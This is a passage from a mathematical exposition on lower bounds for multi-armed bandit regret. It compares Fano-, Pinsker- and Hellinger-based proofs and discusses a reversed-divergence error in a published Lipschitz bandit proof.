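We now take the expectation under $P$. When the learner picks arm $a$, the reward comes from $\nu_a$, so that round's term has expected value $\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\|\nu'_a)$. Summing over rounds and grouping them by arm gives the formula.

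Suppose two Gaussian environments with variance 1 differ only on one arm, whose mean is 0.1 higher in $\nu'$, and the learner pulls that arm 50 times on average in $\nu$. Each pull of that arm contributes $0.1^2/2=0.005$ nats, so the divergence between the transcript distributions under $\nu$ and $\nu'$ is 0.25 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the two error probabilities of any test that uses the transcript to distinguish the environments add up to at least 0.64.

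The pull counts are averages under the first environment. If the extra 0.1 makes the arm the best one, the learner may pull it far more often in $\nu'$, perhaps 2,000 times. Then $\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)$ is 10 nats, although the policy and the two environments are the same. The two directions would be equal for a fixed number of Gaussian observations, so the whole difference here comes from the learner's behaviour.

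The formula depends only on average counts, so the divergence can be a poor guide to how well a test can perform. Suppose a learner ignores the arm with probability 99% and otherwise pulls it 5,000 times. It also averages 50 pulls, so the divergence is again 0.25 nats. But in 99% of runs the transcript contains no evidence about the arm, so the total variation distance is at most 0.01. Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of only 0.35.

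### Stopping at a random time

Many experiments end when the evidence is good enough rather than after a fixed number of rounds. A *stopping time* $\sigma$ is a rule for when to stop that uses only the record so far. "Stop once arm 1 leads by ten" is a stopping time, but "stop at the last round in which arm 1 leads" is not, because it depends on later rounds.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, extend the argument to any stopping time that is finite with probability 1. If $N_a(\sigma)$ counts the pulls of arm $a$ up to $\sigma$, they show that

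$$\mathrm{kl}\big(P(E),P'(E)\big)\;\le\;\sum_{a}\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a)\;\mathbb E_P[N_a(\sigma)]$$

for every event $E$ that the record up to $\sigma$ determines. The right side is the decomposition with the counts taken at the stopping time, and the inequality comes from data processing. They also require the two reward distributions of each arm to be *mutually absolutely continuous*, which means that neither can produce an outcome that the other rules out.

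For example, suppose a learner must name the better of two Gaussian arms with at most a 1% chance of error in every environment, with no limit on the number of pulls. The means differ by 0.1. If we raise the worse arm's mean until it is just ahead, the learner must name that arm with probability at least 99%, up from at most 1% before the change. The divergence must therefore be at least $\mathrm{kl}(0.99,0.01)\approx4.50$ nats. At 0.005 nats per pull, this takes at least 900 pulls of the worse arm on average. Lowering the better arm's mean instead shows that the better arm also needs at least 900 pulls on average, for a total of at least 1,800.

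Choosing a different second environment doubles this bound for the same policy. In the new environment, both arms' means move to just past their midpoint, which reverses their order but changes each by only about 0.05. A pull of either arm then contributes 0.00125 nats, so the learner needs about 3,600 pulls in total. Kaufmann and colleagues show that this bound is tight as the permitted error probability goes to zero, because a stopping rule that Robbins proposed in 1970 matches it.

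### Averaging over pairs

Mutual information compares each transcript law $P_j$ with the mixture $\bar P$. The decomposition does not apply to this comparison directly, because $\bar P$ is generally not the law of the transcript in any single stationary environment. However, KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence to a mixture is at most the average of the divergences to its members. Hence

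$$I(J;H)\;\le\;\frac1{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^M\sum_{j=1}^M\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,P_j).$$

In their template for stationary bandits, Zhang and colleagues substitute this bound into Fano's inequality. Each term now compares two actual environments, and we can compute it from pull counts.

In the $K$-armed family, environments $i$ and $j$ differ on exactly two arms, so for $i\ne j$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_i\,\|\,P_j)=\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\big(\mathbb E_i[N_i]+\mathbb E_i[N_j]\big)\le\frac{T\Delta^2}{2}.$$

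The running example has 64 arms, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.01, so the right side is 0.5 nats. Earlier we assumed that the transcript reveals at most 1 nat. Replacing 1 with 0.5 in the version of Fano's inequality for pull counts raises the lower bound on average regret from 59 to 71, and the bound no longer requires any assumption about the policy.

The average divergence over pairs can be much larger than the mutual information. For the two coins with heads probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, one flip carries 0.368 nats about which coin was flipped. The divergence from either coin to the other is 1.758 nats, so the average over all four ordered pairs, two of which compare a coin with itself, is 0.879 nats. This is more than $\log 2\approx0.693$, the most that any data could reveal about a choice between two coins.

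### Comparing with a reference law

Fano's inequality remains valid if a fixed distribution $Q$ replaces the mixture, though the bound can be weaker. We call $Q$ the *reference law*. The loss has an exact formula:

$$\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,Q)\;=\;I(J;H)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\,\|\,Q).$$

This follows from splitting $\log(P_j/Q)$ into $\log(P_j/\bar P)+\log(\bar P/Q)$. Averaging the first term under $P_j$ and then over $j$ gives the mutual information. The second term does not depend on $j$, so the same two averages reduce to an average under $\bar P$, which is $\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\|Q)$.

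For the two coins, a reference coin with heads probability 0.7 gives 0.455 instead of 0.368. The extra 0.087 is the divergence from the mixture, a fair coin, to the reference coin. Averaging over pairs amounts to using each $P_i$ in turn as the reference, so by the same identity the loss is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\|P_i)$, which is 0.511 nats for the coins.

In bandit proofs the usual reference is the transcript law $P_0$ of the *null environment*, where all arms look alike. For the $K$-armed family, every arm has mean 0 there. Environment $j$ differs from it only on arm $j$, so the decomposition gives

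$$\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,P_0)=\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E_j[N_j],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_j)=\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E_0[N_j].$$

The divergences $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|P_0)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$ behave very differently. In environment $j$, arm $j$ is best, so a good learner pulls it nearly all the time. $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|P_0)$ can therefore reach $T\Delta^2/2$, and for a learner with low regret it comes close to this in every environment. In the null environment, the learner has no reason to favour any arm. Even if it does favour one, the pull counts add up to $T$, so the average of $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$ over the $K$ environments is exactly $T\Delta^2/(2K)$. In the running example, this average is 0.0078 nats, while $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|P_0)$ can be as large as 0.5. The identity above, and so Fano's inequality, requires $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|P_0)$. The smaller $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$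 appears in other kinds of proof, such as Koehler's, which uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality.

$\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|P_0)$ can be much larger than the information the transcript carries about the index $J$ of the best arm. Suppose there are 64 arms, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds. A learner with low regret makes the average of $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|P_0)$ nearly 5,000 nats. But $J$ has only $\log64\approx4.16$ nats of entropy, so the transcript can carry at most that much information about it. By the identity, the rest is $\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\|P_0)$, which measures the evidence that some arm is better than the others, a fact already known from the definition of the family.

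### One round at a time

We can also add up the information as the learner acquires it. Let $H_{t-1}$ be the record of the first $t-1$ rounds. Mutual information has a chain rule too:

$$I(J;H)=\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[I(J;A_t\mid H_{t-1})+I(J;X_t\mid H_{t-1},A_t)\Big].$$

The action terms are all zero. The learner picks $A_t$ using only the record and its own random numbers, so someone who already has the record learns nothing more about $J$ from seeing the choice. Only the rewards are informative:

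$$I(J;H)=\sum_{t=1}^TI(J;X_t\mid H_{t-1},A_t).$$

Raginsky and Rakhlin (2010), in *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming*, apply this formula to an algorithm that tries to minimize an unknown convex function. The algorithm queries one point at a time, and an *oracle* answers with noisy information about the function at that point, such as its value and slope. Nemirovski and Yudin founded the theory of lower bounds for this problem in the 1970s. For any given algorithm, they constructed a function that agrees with all the answers so far but on which the algorithm still performs poorly. According to Raginsky and Rakhlin, the noisy versions of this method needed "fairly contrived noise models".

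Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, applied Fano's inequality to the same kind of problem but avoided the issue of adaptivity. In their construction, each candidate function corresponds to a set of $d$ coins with heads probabilities $\tfrac12\pm\delta$. For each query, the oracle tosses $\ell$ randomly chosen coins and computes its answer from the tosses and the query point. The query does not affect the tosses, so $T$ answers give at most $16\ell T\delta^2$ nats of information about the function, whatever queries the algorithm chooses. This argument does not carry over directly to bandits, where the learner chooses which coin to toss.

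Raginsky and Rakhlin instead keep track of the queries and choose a separate reference distribution for each round. They credit the idea of a reference distribution to Yang and Barron, who used it for independent data, and add the step of first splitting the information into rounds. Their simplest bound is $T$ times the largest divergence between the oracle's answers for any two functions at any query point. This bound ignores the algorithm's behaviour, but another of their bounds uses it. The slope of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so an oracle that returns noisy slopes gives pure noise there. With pure noise as the reference, queries near the minimum contribute very little information.

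For instance, let the function be $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$ with $\theta$ unknown, and let the oracle return the slope $x-\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A query at $x$ then contributes at most $(x-\theta)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats of information on average, which is the error of the point $x$ divided by $\sigma^2$. Consider an algorithm that always queries its current best guess. If its expected error shrank like $t^{-1.5}$, the total information would stay bounded, but estimating $\theta$ with ever greater precision requires an unbounded amount. So no such algorithm can converge faster than $1/t$. Raginsky and Rakhlin call this a "law of diminishing returns" and use it to derive a lower bound of order $\sigma^2/t$ for strongly convex functions.

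In the $K$-armed family, the best arm is the informative one, at least until the learner is sure of it. Let $q$ be the probability, given the record so far, that the arm the learner is about to pull is arm $J$. Its reward has mean $\Delta$ with probability $q$ and mean 0 otherwise. Taking a Gaussian with mean $q\Delta$ as the reference for this round, we find that the pull contributes at most

$$q\,\frac{(1-q)^2\Delta^2}{2}+(1-q)\,\frac{q^2\Delta^2}{2}=\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\,q(1-q).$$

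With 64 arms, $q$ is $\tfrac1{64}$ for the first pull. The limit on the information from one pull is sixteen times higher for an arm that has an even chance of being the best, and it falls to zero as $q$ approaches 1. The limit for the next pull therefore depends on what the learner already knows, which leads to a recursion when rewards are linear. Here the cruder bound $q(1-q)\le\tfrac14$ is enough. It gives $I(J;H)\le T\Delta^2/8$ for every policy, a quarter of the earlier limit. In the running example, the new limit is 0.125 nats, which raises the lower bound on the regret from 71 to 80.

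If the learner fixes all its pulls in advance, they are independent of $J$, and the average value of $q$ is $1/K$ in every round. By the same calculation, the transcript then carries at most $T\Delta^2/(2K)$ nats of information about $J$. An adaptive learner can gain more by steering its pulls towards arms with a higher $q$, for example by staying with an arm only if its early rewards look good.

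Gu, Han and Qian (2025), in *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making*, work out how much this helps for arms that pay 0 or 1, where the best arm has mean $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the others $(1-\Delta)/2$. While $T$ is below about $1/\Delta^2$, adaptivity makes no difference to the order of the information, because there is not enough time to learn about even one arm. Once $T\Delta^2$ is between $\log K$ and $K$, the most informative policy collects on the order of

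$$\frac{T\Delta^2\log K}{K}$$

nats. This is about $\log K$ times as much as fixed pulls can collect, but it is still smaller than a bound of order $T\Delta^2$ by a factor of about $K/\log K$.

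## Why does the plain argument miss the dependence on the number of arms?

In the $K$-armed family, no transcript carries more than $T\Delta^2/2$ nats about $J$. With this limit, the version of Fano's inequality for pull counts gives an average regret of at least

$$T\Delta\left(1-\frac{T\Delta^2/2+\log2}{\log K}\right).$$

The best choice of gap is $\Delta^2=\tfrac{2\log(K/2)}{3T}$, which turns the bound into

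$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^{3/2}\frac{(\log(K/2))^{3/2}}{\log K}\,\sqrt T.$$

For large $K$ this is about $0.54\sqrt{T\log K}$. The true minimax regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, so the plain argument gives the right dependence on $T$ but a bound that grows far too slowly with $K$. Going from 100 arms to 10,000 multiplies $\sqrt K$ by 10 but $\sqrt{\log K}$ by only about 1.4.

With 10,000 arms, $10^8$ rounds and Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the best gap is about 0.00024 and the regret bound is about 14,700. Guessing the most-played arm halves the bound to about 7,300. The textbook bound of Lattimore and Szepesvári, $\tfrac1{27}\sqrt{(K-1)T}$, gives about 37,000.

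With fewer arms, the plain argument can give a larger lower bound than the textbook one because of the constants. For 64 arms and 10,000 rounds, the plain argument gives 84 with pull counts and 42 with the most-played arm, while the textbook bound gives 29. The textbook bound is smaller mostly because its constant, $\tfrac1{27}$, is very conservative. It overtakes the most-played-arm version at about 185 arms and the pull-count version at about 1,100.

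A sharper constant in the information bound doesn't help much either. The limit $T\Delta^2/8$, from adding up the information one round at a time, allows twice the gap. This doubles the regret bound to about 29,400, but the rate is still $\sqrt{T\log K}$.

### Where the bound is wasteful

The plain argument misses this dependence because it bounds the divergence between environments $i$ and $j$ by $T\Delta^2/2$, replacing the expected pulls of arms $i$ and $j$ with their largest possible sum, $T$. The average divergence over all pairs comes close to this bound only if the learner plays arm $i$ in nearly every round of environment $i$, for every $i$. Such a learner would know the best arm almost from the start and have almost no regret. The proof is meant to rule out this learner, but it bounds every learner's information by an amount that only this one could collect.

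Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, do the accounting more carefully. They study problems in which every round affects a different person, such as a patient in a trial, so that good average results do not excuse very poor treatment of the early patients. Their lower bound uses the same $K$-armed Gaussian family. Let $s_t$ be the probability that the learner pulls the best arm in round $t$, averaged over the $K$ environments. They show that round $t$ adds at most $\tfrac{\Delta^2}{2}s_t$ nats, and therefore

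$$I(J;H)\le\frac{\Delta^2}{2}\sum_{t=1}^Ts_t.$$

The plain argument amounts to setting $s_t=1$ throughout.

In the example with 10,000 arms, the proof's figure of 2.8 nats for the learner's information about which arm is best is far too high. At a gap of $\Delta = 0.00024$, it takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$, or 18 million, pulls to tell whether a given arm is better than the rest. The learner can therefore check only about six arms in $10^8$ rounds, and it will almost certainly never find the best one.

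Could we fix this by bounding $s_t$ as well? Each pull is itself a guess at $J$, so if $I_t$ is the information collected before round $t$, then $\mathrm{kl}(s_t,\tfrac1K)\le I_t$. Sarkar and colleagues combine this inequality with their limit on the information per round. Raising the success probability from $s$ to $s+ds$ takes at least $\log(Ks)\,ds$ nats, and a round supplies at most $\tfrac{\Delta^2}{2}s$. So the number of rounds the learner needs before it can pull the best arm half the time is at least

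$$\frac2{\Delta^2}\int_{1/K}^{1/2}\frac{\log(Ks)}{s}\,ds=\frac{(\log(K/2))^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

If we choose $\Delta$ so that this equals $T$, the regret is at least $\tfrac12\sqrt T\log(K/2)$. That is about 42,600 in the example, which beats the textbook bound there. But $\log K$ still grows far more slowly than $\sqrt K$, so this improves the plain argument without repairing it. (For the fairness objectives that Sarkar and colleagues care about, rounds with a small $s_t$ are much more costly, and there the same two inequalities do give the right power of $K$.)

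The same waste can occur in proofs that don't use Fano's inequality. Koehler first compares two environments and bounds the number of pulls of an arm by $T$, which gives a result of order $\sqrt T$ with no dependence on $K$. The plain Fano argument does slightly better only because of the $\log K$ in its denominator.

### Comparing with the null environment

To get $\sqrt{KT}$, we need to count pulls of an arm in an environment where the learner has no reason to favour it. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) explains the idea informally. If all arms look alike, some arm gets at most $T/K$ pulls, which is too few to detect an advantage of about $\sqrt{K/T}$. So if this arm were better by that amount, the learner would probably miss it and incur regret of order $T\sqrt{K/T}=\sqrt{KT}$.

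*The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) turns this into a proof for rewards of 0 or 1. The slightly shorter Gaussian version, which Lattimore and Szepesvári set as an exercise, compares each environment of the $K$-armed family with the null environment.

The fraction $N_j/T$ lies between 0 and 1, and the mean of such a quantity can differ between two laws by at most their total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality and the divergence decomposition,

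$$\mathbb E_j\!\left[\frac{N_j}T\right]\le\mathbb E_0\!\left[\frac{N_j}T\right]+\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_j)}=\frac{\mathbb E_0[N_j]}T+\frac\Delta2\sqrt{\mathbb E_0[N_j]}.$$

Everything on the right is now an average in the null environment. For a single arm this may not say much, because the learner might happen to like that arm. So we average over $j$. The null pull counts add up to $T$, so the first term averages to $1/K$. The square root is concave, so the average of $\sqrt{\mathbb E_0[N_j]}$ is at most $\sqrt{T/K}$. Hence

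$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\mathbb E_j\!\left[\frac{N_j}T\right]\le\frac1K+\frac\Delta2\sqrt{\frac TK},$$

and the average regret over the family is at least

$$T\Delta\left(1-\frac1K-\frac\Delta2\sqrt{\frac TK}\right).$$

The best gap is $\Delta=(1-\tfrac1K)\sqrt{K/T}$, which gives

$$\frac12\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)^2\sqrt{KT}.$$

This is at least $\tfrac18\sqrt{KT}$ for every $K\ge2$, and close to $\tfrac12\sqrt{KT}$ when there are many arms. With 10,000 arms and $10^8$ rounds, the bound is about 500,000, which is 34 times what the plain Fano argument gives. The gap is 0.01 instead of 0.00024. If means must lie between 0 and 1, the argument needs roughly $K\le T$ to keep the gap within that range. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that with fewer rounds than arms, some environment still makes the regret larger than $T/2$.

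This proof uses Pinsker's inequality instead of Fano's. Because total variation is symmetric, Pinsker's inequality lets us use the smaller divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$, whereas the usual form of Fano's inequality does not.

For Bernoulli rewards, Auer and colleagues give the good arm a mean of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and the others a mean of $\tfrac12$. With $\varepsilon=\tfrac14\sqrt{K/T}$ and $T\ge K$, they obtain a regret of at least $\tfrac1{20}\sqrt{KT}$. They study an opponent who can fix any sequence of rewards in advance, but the hard rewards in their proof are random draws from a stationary environment, so the bound also holds for ordinary stochastic bandits.

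Gopalan and John (2014), in *Online Prediction & Learning*, write the proof using the same random guess as the pull-count version of Fano's inequality. Both proofs therefore bound the same probability, one using mutual information and the other by comparison with the null environment.

The textbook bound with the constant $\tfrac1{27}$ arranges the same idea differently. Lattimore and Szepesvári start with an environment where arm 1 has mean $\Delta$ and the rest have mean 0. They then pick the other arm that the policy pulls least, which gets at most $T/(K-1)$ pulls on average. Raising its mean to $2\Delta$ makes it the best arm, while the divergence between the two environments is at most $2T\Delta^2/(K-1)$. If the policy plays arm 1 in at most half the rounds, it has high regret in the first environment, and otherwise it has high regret in the second. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then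 gives a lower bound on the sum of the two regrets. This argument needs only two environments, but the second depends on the policy, and the constant is more than 13 times smaller than $\tfrac12$.

### Repairing the Fano argument

The null-environment proof leaves open whether Fano's inequality could prove the right rate. Gu and colleagues show that it can, using another measure of distance as an intermediate step to bound the mutual information itself by a quantity that counts pulls in the null environment. Their rewards are Bernoulli, but the same steps work for the Gaussian family.

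The *squared Hellinger distance* between $P$ and $Q$ is

$$\mathrm H^2(P,Q)=\sum_i\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2,$$

again with an integral for continuous observations. It is symmetric, and it never exceeds the KL divergence in either direction. For the 90% coin and the fair coin it is 0.211, while the two KL divergences are 0.368 and 0.511. Its square root $\mathrm H$ also satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not.

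**From KL to Hellinger.** In general, KL divergence can be far larger than squared Hellinger distance, or even infinite. It can't be that much larger when the ratio of the two probabilities is bounded, and here it is. The mixture $\bar P$ contains each $P_j$ with weight $1/K$, so no transcript is more than $K$ times as likely under $P_j$ as under $\bar P$. A lemma that Yang and Barron published in 1998 then gives

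$$\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\|\,\bar P)\le(2+\log K)\,\mathrm H^2(P_j,\bar P).$$

*Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (2015) has a short proof of this kind of inequality. Let $r$ be the likelihood ratio $P_j/\bar P$. The KL divergence is the average of $r\log r-r+1$ under $\bar P$, and the squared Hellinger distance is the average of $(\sqrt r-1)^2$. The first function is at most $2+\log r$ times the second when $r\ge1$, and at most twice the second when $r<1$. Since $r$ never exceeds $K$, the KL divergence is at most $2+\log K$ times the squared Hellinger distance.

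**From the mixture to the null environment.** By the triangle inequality, and because $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$,

$$\mathrm H^2(P_j,\bar P)\le2\,\mathrm H^2(P_j,P_0)+2\,\mathrm H^2(P_0,\bar P).$$

Squared Hellinger distance is convex, so the last distance is at most the average of $\mathrm H^2(P_0,P_i)$ over the family. Averaging over $j$ as well, we get

$$\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\mathrm H^2(P_j,\bar P)\le\frac4K\sum_{j=1}^K\mathrm H^2(P_0,P_j).$$

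**Back to KL, in the other direction.** Symmetry now allows us to bound $\mathrm H^2(P_0,P_j)$ by $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$, whose average over $j$ is exactly $T\Delta^2/(2K)$. Altogether,

$$I(J;H)\;\le\;4(2+\log K)\cdot\frac{T\Delta^2}{2K}\;=\;\frac{2(2+\log K)\,T\Delta^2}{K}.$$

Putting this into Fano's inequality gives an average regret of at least

$$T\Delta\left(1-\frac{2T\Delta^2}{K}\Big(1+\frac2{\log K}\Big)-\frac{\log2}{\log K}\right).$$

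The $\log K$ in the information bound cancels the $\log K$ in Fano's denominator, so a gap equal to a small constant times $\sqrt{K/T}$ keeps the bracket above a positive constant for large $K$, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. With 10,000 arms and $10^8$ rounds, the best gap is about 0.0036 and the regret bound is about 219,000. At that gap, the proof limits the learner's information to 2.8 nats, the same amount as in the plain argument. But the rewards in this family are far more informative, so the plain argument's limit at this gap would have been about 630 nats.

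The table compares the proofs, with the gap chosen to make each bound as large as possible. The textbook row is the stated theorem.

| Proof | 64 arms, $10^4$ rounds | $10^4$ arms, $10^8$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Fano, most-played arm | 42 | 7,300 |
| Plain Fano, pull counts | 84 | 14,700 |
| Textbook bound, two environments | 29 | 37,000 |
| Fano after the change of divergence | 136 | 219,000 |
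| Null environment and Pinsker | 388 | 500,000 |

When the gap is well below $\sqrt{K/T}$ but the learner has time to check many arms, its chance of finding the best arm is of order $T\Delta^2/K$. If it finds the arm, it can keep playing it until it is nearly certain, and the transcript then carries close to $\log K$ nats. The information is therefore roughly the chance of success multiplied by $\log K$. Fano's inequality divides this by $\log K$, so the logarithms cancel and leave the chance of success.

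A learner that must fix its pulls in advance can't concentrate on a promising arm in this way. According to Gu and colleagues, it needs on the order of $K\log K/\Delta^2$ pulls to identify the best arm, while an adaptive learner needs only $K/\Delta^2$. Any correct bound on an adaptive learner's information must allow for this advantage, and the factor $2+\log K$ does.

Gu and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this is the first proof of lower bounds for multi-armed bandits by mutual information and Fano's inequality. That is too strong as stated, because the plain argument also proves a lower bound, but it is reasonable as a claim about the correct rate. *On Bits and Bandits* (Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) had earlier claimed to recover $\sqrt{KT}$ with a Fano-based method. More recently, *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy*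 (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) obtained the factor $\sqrt K$ from a form of Fano's inequality that uses the reverse divergence directly.

Fano's inequality is probably not worth using for the minimax regret of the $K$-armed bandit, since the null-environment proof is simpler and gives a larger constant. It is more useful for bounding the probability that a learner finds the best arm with too little time. Suppose there are a million arms and $T\Delta^2=1{,}000$, enough to check about a thousand of them. The null-environment argument shows that any guess at the best arm is right with probability at most 1.6%. With the repaired information bound, Fano's inequality lowers this to about 0.4%, and the advantage grows with the number of arms. Gu and colleagues also show that choosing a better reference law would not close the gap between the two bounds, because for some learners the average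 total variation distance is large whatever the reference.

### Algorithms that reach the rate

A lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ is tight only if some algorithm achieves it. For years the best known guarantees were slightly worse. EXP3, which picks arms with probabilities based on exponential weights, has regret of at most $2.7\sqrt{KT\log K}$. The known worst-case guarantee for UCB1, which plays the arm with the highest plausible mean, was of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$. It was unclear whether the logarithmic gap came from the algorithms or from a weakness in the lower bound.

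Audibert and Bubeck (2009), in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits*, showed that they came from the algorithms. Their MOSS algorithm is a modification of UCB1 for stationary environments with rewards between 0 and 1. After $s$ pulls of an arm, MOSS gives it the score

$$\text{average reward}+\sqrt{\frac{\max\{\log(T/(Ks)),\,0\}}{s}}$$

and then plays the arm with the highest score. The bonus for uncertainty disappears once an arm has had $T/K$ pulls. By then its mean is known to within about $\sqrt{K/T}$, the gap in the hardest environments, so further exploration is not worth its cost. They prove that the regret of MOSS is at most $49\sqrt{KT}$, and report that careful tuning lowers the constant to 5.7.

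However, when the gaps are fixed and $T$ grows, the bound for MOSS has an extra factor of $K$ compared with the bound for UCB1. Audibert and Bubeck therefore expect UCB1 to do better in the long run, if the bounds reflect how the algorithms behave.

Their second algorithm, INF, handles an opponent who may choose the rewards arbitrarily. Like EXP3, it estimates the total reward each arm would have earned and plays arms with higher estimates more often. EXP3 turns the estimates into probabilities with an exponential function, while INF allows other functions, and with a suitable power function its regret is at most $15\sqrt{KT}$. Since the opponent can choose a stationary environment, the lower bound applies here too, and both problems have a minimax regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

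The constant is less settled. If we choose $\varepsilon$ optimally, the Bernoulli lower bound of Auer and colleagues approaches $\tfrac14\sqrt{KT}$ when $K$ is large and $T$ is much larger than $K$. The tuned guarantee for MOSS is about 23 times larger.

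## What happens when the divergence is taken in the wrong direction?

The usual form of Fano's inequality needs $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|P_0)$, but pull counts in the null environment limit only the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$. Since the reverse divergence averages just $T\Delta^2/(2K)$ in the $K$-armed family, it is tempting to put that number straight into Fano's inequality and skip the detour through Hellinger distance. The average regret would then be at least

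$$T\Delta\left(1-\frac{T\Delta^2/(2K)+\log2}{\log K}\right),$$

which for large $K$ and the best gap is about $0.54\sqrt{KT\log K}$.

This cannot be a lower bound, because MOSS keeps the regret below a constant multiple of $\sqrt{KT}$. The constant in MOSS's guarantee is loose, so the two formulas contradict each other only when $K$ is extremely large. But a valid lower bound can't exceed the regret an algorithm achieves for any value of $K$.

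### A record that names the answer

A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the record is always blank in the null environment. In environment $j$ it is blank with probability $M^{-\alpha}$, and otherwise it shows the number $j$. The blank record is the only one that can occur under $P_0$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_j)=\log\frac{1}{M^{-\alpha}}=\alpha\log M.$$

Anyone who reads the number off the record finds $J$ with probability at least $1-M^{-\alpha}$.

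With a million environments and $\alpha=\tfrac14$, the reverse divergence is 3.45 nats, a quarter of $\log M\approx13.8$. Using 3.45 in place of the mutual information in Fano's inequality would give an error probability of at least 70% for every guess, but the true error probability is 3.2%. The mutual information is 13.4 nats, and $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|P_0)$ is infinite.

The reverse divergence does not capture this because it averages over the records that occur in the null environment, and those are all blank. It depends on how rarely environment $j$ produces a blank record, but not on what the other records contain. An adaptive learner can produce transcripts like these, because in environment $j$ it will probably notice arm $j$ eventually and then keep pulling it.

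### A disputed logarithm in Lipschitz bandits

This mistake has occurred in a published proof. In a *Lipschitz bandit*, the arms are the points of the cube $[0,1]^d$, and the mean reward $f(x)$ cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, so that $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\|x-y\|$. Rewards carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Singh (2020), in *Continuum-Armed Bandits*, gives minimax rates for a wide range of smoothness classes. For Lipschitz functions with $L$ fixed, the claimed lower bound on the regret is of order

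$$T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}\left(\sigma^2\log\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\right)^{\frac1{d+2}}.$$

The proof uses $M$ functions, each zero except for one narrow bump, and no two bumps overlap. The null environment is the zero function. A learner can visit at most one bump per round, so Singh bounds the average of $\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_j)$ by counting visits under the zero function. The proof then applies a lemma stating that if this average is at most $\tfrac1{16}\log M$, any method of guessing the function errs with probability at least $\tfrac18$ in some environment.

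Ozaki and Liu (2026), in *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm in Lipschitz Bandits*, found that the lemma reverses the arguments of the KL divergence. Singh presents it as a simplified form of a theorem in Tsybakov's textbook on nonparametric estimation, but that theorem assumes a bound on $\mathrm{KL}(P_j\|P_0)$. The mistake is easy to make because the order makes no difference when the noise is Gaussian and the query points are fixed in advance.

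Ozaki and Liu show that the lemma is false, not merely unproved, by constructing a counterexample with $M=16^{16}$ environments. It resembles the blank-record example, except that every outcome has positive probability in every environment, so no divergence is infinite. The reverse divergence is at most $\log16$, which equals $\tfrac1{16}\log M$, yet a simple guess is wrong with probability at most $\tfrac1{16}$ in each environment.

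The lemma also fails for ordinary bandit transcripts. In the $K$-armed family with $T=K\log K/(8\Delta^2)$, the average reverse divergence is exactly $\tfrac1{16}\log K$. But according to Gu and colleagues, an adaptive learner needs only on the order of $K/\Delta^2$ pulls to identify the best arm. For large $K$, $T$ is much larger than this, so the learner's error probability can be well below $\tfrac18$.

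### The correct rate

Ozaki and Liu replace the lemma with Pinsker's inequality, which accepts either divergence. They divide the cube into $M=k^d$ smaller cubes of side $1/k$ and place a bump of height $h\le L/(2k)$ in one of them. The argument is then the null-environment proof with bumps in place of arms, and the average regret is at least

$$Th\left(1-\frac1M-\frac{h}{2\sigma}\sqrt{\frac TM}\right).$$

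The usual trade-off between the number of bumps and their height balances when $k$ is about $(L^2T/\sigma^2)^{1/(d+2)}$. Once $T\ge\sigma^2\max\{L^{-2},L^d\}$, this gives a worst-case regret of at least

$$\tfrac1{16}\,(L^d\sigma^2)^{\frac1{d+2}}\,T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}.$$

For example, with $d=L=\sigma=1$ and a million rounds, there are 100 bumps of height 0.005. The formula for the average regret gives about 3,700, and the simplified bound gives 625.

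Pinsker's inequality is useful only if $Th^2/(\sigma^2M)$ stays below a constant. The reversed lemma would let this ratio grow like $\log M$, which would allow taller bumps. The extra factor $(\log T)^{1/(d+2)}$ comes from this added height.

Could the extra factor be true anyway, with only the proof at fault? Ozaki and Liu rule this out with an algorithm. It runs MOSS on a grid of $m^d$ points and ignores the rest of the cube. For functions with values between 0 and 1, and at least as many rounds as grid points, its regret is at most

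$$\frac{L\sqrt d\,T}{2m}+39\,\sigma\sqrt{m^dT}+m^d.$$

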